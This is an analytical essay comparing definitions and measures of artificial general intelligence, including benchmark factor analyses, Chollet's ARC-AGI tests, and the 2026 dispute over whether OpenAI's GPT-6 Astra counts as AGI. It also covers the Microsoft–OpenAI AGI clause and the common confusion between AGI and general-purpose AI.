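In support of the new measure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the same percentage can reflect different levels of ability on different tests. Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro reached 67%. The 67% is not an updated AGI score, because these benchmarks do not test whether a model can learn and remember over time.

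### Is there a general factor in AI test scores?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense than most AI researchers. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. "General" here refers to a correlation between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

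Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The data covered 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. Krakauer used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

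The general factor was strong. Eight benchmarks had enough data for comparison, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, one factor explained 90% of the variation. In people, *g* typically explains 40 to 60%.

Part of that 90% comes from the passage of time, because old models are bad at everything and new ones are good at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend, the figure fell to 77%. The factor also weakened between generations:

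| Period of release | Models | Share explained, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall as specialisation. Early on, the companies were all training larger models on more data, so every ability improved together. Later, some of them concentrated on long chains of reasoning, coding or tool use. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish the last step. There were also signs in the later models of a second factor separating hard reasoning from broad recall, though Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm it. In all seven analyses with enough models for a proper significance test, only the general factor was significant.

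Krakauer's further claim that models gain some abilities at the expense of others is more doubtful. It rests on the correlations left after subtracting the general factor, most of which were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a factor, the remainders must add up to roughly zero for each model, and this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and advanced science, are more informative than the average.

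None of this shows whether a given model is an AGI. A general factor describes how scores vary together across many models, and a group of weak models could have a very strong general factor. The five benchmarks also didn't test memory, sight or hearing, where GPT-5 lost most of its points. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found a factor that explained about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it "achievement" instead of intelligence because the tests mostly reward what a model has already learned.

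### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, the Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) separates this into three conditions: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and be highly autonomous. The definition does not require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking.

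This definition is attractive because it addresses what most people want to know about AGI, whether it could replace them at work. It is also harder to satisfy with good exam results, because a model that can answer every question about accounting must also be able to close the books at the end of the month, chase missing invoices and notice when something looks wrong.

However, the charter does not specify how to measure "most" work. Counting occupations, hours or wages would give different answers. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, objects that deciding what is "economically valuable" is a value judgement. Caring for an elderly parent at home, for example, is unpaid, even though nursing homes charge for the same care. The work that counts as economically valuable also changes over time. People used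 to earn a living doing arithmetic by hand, but that work lost nearly all its market value once machines could do it.

Physical work is another difficulty because OpenAI's charter does not exclude it. Whether a system without a body could qualify therefore depends on how much of the economy consists of work like lifting, building and cleaning. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical work out of their definition and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could therefore reach an AGI score of 100% and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

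Variants of the economic definition can set quite different targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, adopted a version close to the charter's. But it only requires systems to work "at or above" the human level, and it emphasises task performance instead of autonomy. Both changes make the definition easier to meet.

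The wording of a definition can also greatly affect forecasts. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. The survey told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so the gap is not explained by Sarma and colleagues' point that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. The 69-year difference probably has more to do with how people respond to the words "tasks" and "occupations". Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of the same definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

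OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used a cruder economic standard based on profit alone, treating AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Profit depends on prices, competitors and marketing, so it is a poor measure of what a system can do.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet rejects both exam results and work output as measures of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can give a system skill at any particular task with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program is skilled at chess, but the intelligence involved may belong mostly to the people who wrote it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how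 much it practiced, and how different the new tasks were from the practice.

Leaving out some of the weights, Chollet's formula comes to this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

One way to measure intelligence is by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 100 games and the other after 10 million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure, though both would score about the same on a test of playing strength. On this view, an AGI can learn new skills about as efficiently as people can, across a similar range.

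The exact quantities in the formula are impossible to calculate, so Chollet designed a practical test, now called ARC-AGI. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. This is meant to keep solvers' prior knowledge roughly equal, so that differences in score reflect learning.

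ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, has made them harder as models improved. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in a small game-like world without instructions, so it has to discover the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as a minimal combination of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Scoring follows Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score reflects both whether the solver finishes a level and how many actions it needs compared with people.

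Models' scores have risen quickly on each version of ARC-AGI. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and GPT-5.5 had reached 85% by April 2026 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people solved all of it and leading models scored under 1% (Harvey, 2026, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*). Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up.

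These results are evidence of better learning, but the tests capture only part of Chollet's definition. The formula also counts the experience a model gained during training, which may include vast numbers of similar puzzles, while counting actions measures only experience inside the game. Difficulty perceiving the puzzles can also lower scores. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, after which models did much worse.

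Chollet's definition also leaves out much of what people usually want from an AGI. Knowledge itself doesn't count towards it, but a brilliant learner that had never studied medicine would initially be no use in a hospital. ARC Prize acknowledges that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is an AGI.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Definitions with a single finish line invite arguments about whether a system has crossed it. Morris and colleagues tried to avoid this with their grid of performance against breadth. They filled in the cells with examples from about 2023:

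| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Calculator software | People doing online piecework, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Emerging | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None ("artificial superintelligence") |

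The "Narrow" column shows that great ability does not require breadth. AlphaFold was already better than any person at predicting protein structures when the best general systems had reached only "Emerging". A definition that treats AI progress as a single line from narrow to general to superintelligent has no place for a "superhuman narrow" system. The rows do not measure performance alone, since Morris and colleagues put the calculator in the "No AI" row, below every other level, despite its superhuman arithmetic.

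"General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, which is part of Chollet's idea. ChatGPT counts as "Emerging AGI" on this grid, so AGI had already arrived in its weakest form. Morris and colleagues suggest that the next level up, "Competent AGI", better fits most earlier uses of the term.

A single model can occupy more than one cell of the grid. The best language models of 2023 were at the "emerging" level as general systems but at the higher "competent" level in a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code. Krakauer describes the framework as placing current systems at competent narrow AI and not at any level of AGI, but it also places them at emerging AGI.

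Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do in tests, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They want the tests to resemble tasks that people value. On their separate autonomy scale, the same AI could serve as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or independent agent.

The grid's main weakness is that it has no list of tasks. Nobody can say that a system reaches the 50th percentile "across most tasks" until someone decides what the tasks are and who counts as a skilled adult at each. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, presents the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues as a way to fill this gap. 吴 reports that DeepMind now also divides AGI into ten mental dimensions for testing.

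### Universal intelligence

All of these definitions depend on people, either as the standard of comparison or as the source of the tasks. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter tried to do without them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

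Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze, a game or a stock market. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that measures success.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
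- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy example with two environments shows how this works. The simple one takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8, and the complex one takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119. A second agent that earns 0.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.094. The second agent has the higher average reward, but the first scores higher because simple environments count for more.

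Nobody can calculate the true value, mainly because K can't be computed. To find the shortest program that simulates an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always tell whether a program will stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Researchers can only approximate the value by testing agents on a sample of environments. AGI Society mentions one such attempt, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "anytime" intelligence test, which generates interactive environments automatically and adjusts to agents of different speeds and abilities.

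A deeper problem is that the weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, and the formula does not single out a correct language. The formula is therefore less universal than its name suggests. If an environment takes 20 more bits to describe in one language than in another, its weight in the first is about a million times smaller. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a suitably strange language, even a very simple agent can score near the top of the scale.

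Legg and Hutter's formula also gives more weight to simpler tasks, which fits poorly with human concerns. Nursing a patient or running a company takes a great many bits to describe, so success at either would barely affect the total score. The formula defines a scale of intelligence but sets no threshold for AGI. Its value is mostly theoretical. It gives researchers a precise meaning for "general" that does not assume a human body, education or job.

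### What each definition requires

| Definition | Breadth | Performance | Autonomy | Real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten mental abilities; no physical ones | A highly proficient, well-educated adult in all ten | Not required | Not required |
| Economic output (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Required, to a high degree | Must be able to do real work; unclear whether anyone must employ it |
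| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Unfamiliar tasks across a range like that of people | Learns about as efficiently as people | Not in the definition, though ARC-AGI-3 requires unaided exploration | Not required |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Graded, from an unskilled person to better than everyone | Graded separately; no level requires it | Not required, but tests should resemble valued tasks |
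| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Every environment a computer could simulate, with simple ones counting most | Expected reward; no human comparison or pass mark | Built in, since the agent chooses every action | Not required |

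## Why no definition of AGI has been agreed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, some people were calling it AGI, some said it was not, and others called it a barely competent form of AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize, which ran the test behind much of the excitement, declined to call Astra AGI.

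OpenAI's own leaders did not agree either. Huxiu counts three answers in ten days: Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was not quite there; Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there; and then Brockman announced the new era.

### One model, several verdicts

On ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own features. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can see, remember and do. Astra plays each game over many separate requests, and under the standard harness it carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

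Better memory, rather than more reasoning, seems to explain the gap. When ARC Prize set the reasoning effort to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result under the standard harness.

The adapter is arguably closer to the conditions for human players, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which is also the same for every company's model. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months is still very large.

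Astra also did remarkably well on efficiency, which is central to ARC Prize's idea of AGI. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to go on separating people from AI. It still withheld the label, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* showed models from Google and Anthropic above 97% too. (The list gives GPT-6 99.95%, so its figures do not all come from the standard harness.)

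AGI Society compared Astra with a longer history of proposed tests and noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI's reported results for Astra varied by subject, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. This is not direct evidence about Astra, because a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it.

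#### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do eight tasks from a list of ten by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks and ruled out using ten completely separate systems.

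Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage only four of the ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases. The other four, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book or making a Nobel-calibre discovery, would stretch the most proficient people alive. A system that matched ordinary adults and experts on all of their tasks would score six, two short of the pass mark. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the tasks as things a well-educated adult can do, which is wrong for most of them.

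When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks in the bet, as far as he knew (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Some of Astra's results come close, though. ARC-AGI-3 resembles learning a new video game, and formalising the Navier–Stokes proof resembles turning written proofs into symbolic form. But the bet requires success with "almost any" new game, and a later clarification of the proof task requires success on 20 papers out of 20. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC-AGI result impressive but not proof of AGI, and predicted trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

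*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. The bet's criteria are very demanding, but they were set 20 months before Astra, so they are not an example of moved goalposts. Forrester bases its claim that AGI has arrived on criteria it published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains, yet its first stage of AGI requires only effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could therefore pass that stage without being autonomous or general.

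#### Money as a test

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work, according to EconoTimes (2026). TNW reports that in independent tests, Astra improved on long knowledge-work tasks but fell by roughly the same amount on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

Huang had already declared AGI in March, by a different economic standard. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion, and Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." Roytburg credits Huang with this definition, but Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was Fridman's. Huang added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Nobody has yet shown that Astra can build such a company, and the technology analyst Gil Luria called the idea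 "a hypothetical".

The economist Basil Halperin prefers to watch real interest rates (rates after inflation). Halperin's rule of thumb is that they should rise about one percentage point for every extra point of growth that investors expect, and Astra barely moved them. But this measure reflects what investors expect AI to do for the economy. A system could match people at every mental task without affecting rates for years if companies were slow to adopt it.

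#### AGI since 2023

Several years before the dispute over Astra, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language may be "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, brain damage can destroy language but leave mathematical and chess ability intact. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models don't separate abilities so cleanly.

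Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet, and that it would read far less than we do and learn much better. Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about whether an inefficient learner can count as generally intelligent, but apparently not about what language models can do.

| Standard | What it asks for | Astra, September 2026 |
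|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Abilities beyond those that developers directly trained | AGI, like the chatbots of 2023 |
| Forrester, first stage | Effective work in one domain under close supervision | AGI, but "barely competent" |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Meaningful progress, no claim of AGI |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks, some at the limit of human ability | Not shown; no task passed, by Marcus's account |
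| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Undecided |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Building a company worth $1 billion | Undecided; no example |

More testing could settle some of these rows, but it could not tell anyone which row to use.

### "Human level" and "general" compared with what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that most claims about AGI are not false but undefined. The argument goes roughly like this:

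1. "Human level" needs a group of humans to compare with, and people differ greatly in ability, education and access to tools.
2. "General" needs a set of tasks. If the set contains every possible task, no machine can qualify, because some problems are provably beyond any computer.
3. If someone shrinks the set until a machine can qualify, the choice of tasks does most of the work.
4. So "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success, and what resources the system may use.

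Majumdar turns the last step into a formula. Written simply, it is a weighted average:

generality = sum over all tasks of (share of that task × performance on it within a fixed budget)

Suppose a system scores 0.95 at paperwork and 0.30 at planning house repairs, and the pass mark is 0.80. If paperwork makes up 90% of the tasks, the system scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885 and passes. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the same system scores 0.625 and fails.

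The acceptable rate of failure matters just as much. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A 50% success rate might be acceptable for a research assistant trying out ideas, but not for a system running payroll.

AGI can be a coherent idea even without an agreed definition. "Tall" also means nothing without a comparison, since a tall child is shorter than most adults, but we can use the word once we know who is being compared. Hendrycks and colleagues supplied many of the missing details for AGI when they listed ten abilities and a standard for each. In Information Age, the governance researcher Rebecca Johnson does not think Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a fair reply to Brockman and Huang, who named no standard, but it is too strong as a reply to someone who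 does name one.

Majumdar's more dramatic results also need careful interpretation. One is that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. With the simple average above, this can happen only to a system already close to the pass mark, because replacing 1% of the tasks moves an average on a scale from 0 to 1 by at most 0.01. Another result is that no computable procedure can always decide correctly whether a system is AGI. The argument uses the kind of reasoning behind Rice's theorem, which rules out a perfect general method for checking almost any interesting fact about what programs do. Engineers face the same limit when they test ordinary software, and they can still gather good evidence about a particular program.

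### A word that carries approval

Even people who accept the need for a list of tasks may never agree on one. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", whose proper use competent speakers keep disputing because applying them both describes something and expresses approval of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to AGI. Calling a machine intelligent is partly a way of rating it highly. Intelligence also has several ingredients, such as knowledge, reasoning and speed of learning, and two people can weigh these differently without either making a factual mistake. Tests can measure how much of each ingredient a system has, but not how much each should count, so more evidence about what AI can do may not end the disagreement.

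The paper claims only a partial fit with Gallie's account, and leaves open whether the rivals agree on an example of general intelligence. Its best evidence is from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the team's description of what the model did, but disputed whether it counted as "sparks" of AGI.

Approval also brings money and attention, so people have a stake in whether a system counts as AGI. TNW (2026) notes that Huang's post about Astra was a reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's Texas campus, and that it mentioned the Nvidia chips used in training. Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus has a stake too, because he has made a public bet on the outcome, and Forrester's article ends by inviting clients to book a session. These interests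 don't make any of them wrong, but they are a good reason to carry out the audit that the paper recommends, which asks who wrote a definition, who gains from it, and who can check or change it.

If the Gallie argument is even roughly right, people could go on disagreeing about whether a system is AGI even if it were far more capable than Astra. The continuing dispute therefore does not prove that AGI has yet to arrive, although Huxiu argues that it would have ended if Astra had crossed the line. Astronomers defined "planet" by official decree in 2006, but nobody has that kind of authority over "AGI".

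### Are people general?

Most definitions take human intelligence as the model of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think this is a mistake. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Their case has three premises:

- Evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to survival, such as walking and seeing, which is why these feel easy.
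- People are poor at many other tasks even after a lifetime of practice. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.
- With limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They conclude that human intelligence is specialised, and that a "general" intelligence modelled on people is a contradiction in terms.

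Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these.

The argument is right about real people, but its conclusion follows only if "general" means "able to do everything". People usually use the word more loosely. A general store does not stock every product, but it still differs from a shoe shop. Likewise, a person can be far more general than a chess program without playing chess as well as it does. The argument does undermine the habit of treating the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", as a natural endpoint.

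Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Real tasks share a lot of structure, which is presumably why training on text gives a model so many different abilities. So the theorem does not rule out a single system that does well at most of what people do.

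They anticipate the objection that this is just semantics. They reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, because researchers who think people are general may aim at copying people and neglect useful things that people cannot do. They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. This shifts attention to how quickly a system learns, which is easier to measure than the ability to do everything. But someone still has to decide what is "important", which is no easier than deciding what is economically valuable.

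### When a vague target is good enough

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the destination of a road trip. A vague destination can still guide the trip, but people naturally argue more about its exact location as they get closer. On this view, the dispute over Astra is what we should expect from a field that is getting close to AGI.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that OpenAI originally expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI. He says it "hasn't played out like that at all", and AGI now seems to him "almost this blurry thing". The company still built a series of increasingly capable models with AGI as its goal.

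The comparison does not explain why the answers are so far apart. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think AGI had arrived by 2023. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. People who cannot agree whether AGI arrived three years ago disagree about more than the exact threshold.

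A target that is good enough for research may be useless as a condition in a contract, where someone gains or loses rights on the day it is met.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and eventually committed a total of $13 billion. In return, it received exclusive commercial rights to OpenAI's models and a share of revenue. OpenAI insisted on an exception, now usually called the AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to protect OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity by preventing one company from owning such an important technology.

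Huxiu traces how the clause changed. Its account is second-hand and dates the charter's definition of AGI to 2015, three years too early, so its details may be unreliable.

| Date | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived |
|---|---|
| Early agreements | OpenAI's board declares it; the contract gives no clear definition |
| 2023 | A second trigger is added: systems able to generate profits of reportedly about $100 billion |
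| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI |
| February 2026 | A joint statement says the definition and the process have not changed |
| April 2026 | The triggers are gone; Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030 |

The original clause let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been achieved, even though OpenAI had a large stake in the answer. An early declaration would have freed the company from its obligations, while Microsoft had strong reasons to want a late one. Without a definition, neither side could have shown that the other was wrong.

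The profit threshold was a definite number, but profit is a poor measure of ability. Microsoft would have kept its rights for as long as the system earned little, however capable it was.

The expert panel dealt with OpenAI's conflict of interest. It did less to settle what AGI means, because independent experts can disagree about that as sharply as companies do. A panel that included Walsh, Agüera y Arcas and Bach would have had trouble agreeing on whether Astra was AGI, unless the contract specified which standard to apply.

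The dates the two companies adopted in April 2026 apply whether or not they agree on what AGI is. Huxiu reports that Brockman confirmed the change at the Astra briefing, saying that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. When the Stratechery interviewer said he thought AGI was finally out of the agreement, Brockman did not correct him.

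This sequence does not prove that the companies dropped the clause because nobody could define AGI. Huxiu declines to infer a motive, and companies have many commercial reasons to prefer fixed dates. But the change removed a safeguard as well as the ambiguity, because Microsoft now keeps its licence even if OpenAI builds AGI, by anyone's definition, before 2032.

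## Why the three categories are confused

People confuse the three categories partly because AGI has no agreed definition. But writers also mix up AGI with general-purpose AI, and general-purpose AI with narrow AI, in ways that none of the main definitions support.

### Similar words

Written out in full, "general-purpose artificial intelligence" contains every word of "artificial general intelligence" and adds only "purpose". With that word added, "general" describes what people can use the AI for rather than the intelligence itself.

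In February 2026, the German technology news site heise online blurred this distinction in its coverage of that year's Safety Report. Its article, *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), refers to general-purpose AI as "models and systems of general artificial intelligence", which have "continuously and rapidly improved". A reader who knew the term AGI would naturally conclude that AGI existed and that Bengio's panel was tracking its progress, but the panel calls AGI hypothetical in its own glossary. Readers could work out the real subject only from the examples, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and from the remark that these systems still fail at simple tasks like counting objects.

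Heise online translated the English article from German with technical assistance, and its editors reviewed the translation, so the mistake could have happened in either language. It is avoidable in German. The German text of the EU AI Act uses "KI-Modell mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck", roughly "AI model with a general purpose", which separates "general" from "intelligence". The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) also avoided the mistake in its English press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). The 2026 edition had dropped the panel's earlier warning against confusing the two terms, though a journalist on a deadline might have missed the warning anyway.

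### A scheme with only two categories

In March 2023, while the European Parliament was working on the AI Act, Madiega wrote in a research note for it that scientists largely recognise two broad categories of AI, "artificial narrow intelligence" and AGI. The note describes narrow systems as trained on well-labelled data to do specific tasks in a predefined environment. ChatGPT plainly did not fit that description, which left only the AGI category. Madiega called general-purpose AI "a new wave of AGI technologies", which implies that AGI had already been on the market for some time.

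Coursera's *Artificial General Intelligence vs. AI*, an explainer from a company that sells online courses, uses the same two categories but puts ChatGPT in the other one, narrow AI. It says that the AI companies use today is narrow, and describes ChatGPT as designed for "specific tasks like answering questions and generating text". But answering questions is a broader task than playing chess, because the questions can be about tax law, cookery or grief. The explainer also says that ChatGPT outperforms people at many tasks, including coding, and scored in the top 10% on a bar exam.

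Coursera's explainer gives reasons for thinking that ChatGPT is not AGI, such as its lack of manual dexterity and its inability to set its own goals. Whether or not these are good reasons, they don't show that ChatGPT is narrow unless everything short of AGI is narrow, and that assumption causes the confusion. The explainer also treats "strong AI" and "artificial superintelligence" as the same thing, and adds self-awareness to the requirements.

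Boyington (2025) makes a different mistake in *What is artificial general intelligence?*, an explainer for edX, another seller of online courses. Boyington describes AGI as not yet available, but gives the example of a healthcare advisor that interprets lab results or diagnoses conditions. A program that only interprets lab results is narrow, however good it is. A chatbot can attempt the same job, and in a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,000 Americans, 16% had used conversational AI for medical advice. So the example doesn't show the breadth that is supposed to make AGI different.

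Even a more careful definition can leave out the middle category. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a university glossary entry, includes a human-level standard and notes that no test of AGI is universally accepted. But it contrasts AGI only with a system that performs well on "a single, narrow task".

The division of AI into narrow AI and AGI probably survives because it used to work. Goertzel and others promoted the term "AGI" as a contrast to narrow AI before there were chatbots that could attempt almost any task but did many of them badly. Morris and colleagues rated breadth and performance separately, so their scheme can classify a chatbot as broad even if it doesn't match human performance.

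### Companies that sell one and promise the other

OpenAI sells general-purpose AI and says that it is trying to build AGI. When Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a customer could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had reached that goal and was now selling AGI.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, writes that firms building very large models "constantly" assert that AGI is months or weeks away. This seems exaggerated. The evidence it cites includes the 2023 "sparks" paper, which was about an existing model, not a date. Demis Hassabis, whose company sells the Gemini models, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", according to Todd. The companies often talk about AGI, but their forecasts differ.

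Their forecasts also appear in teaching material. Boyington's explainer names Jensen Huang among the experts who believe that AI may be able to pass human tests as soon as 2029. Huang runs a company that sells AI chips, but a beginner would not learn from the explainer that he has a commercial interest in the forecast. Less than a year after the explainer appeared, he said on a podcast that AGI had been achieved.

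Calling a product AGI can lead people to expect too much of it, but Todd worries that it will lead them to take AGI too lightly. He calls the claim that we already have AGI "rhetorically deflationary" because earlier warnings about AGI start to look silly if it is already here and life goes on much as before. The worry is reasonable. Most of those warnings were about systems that could do nearly everything people can do, so a chatbot labelled AGI does not test them.

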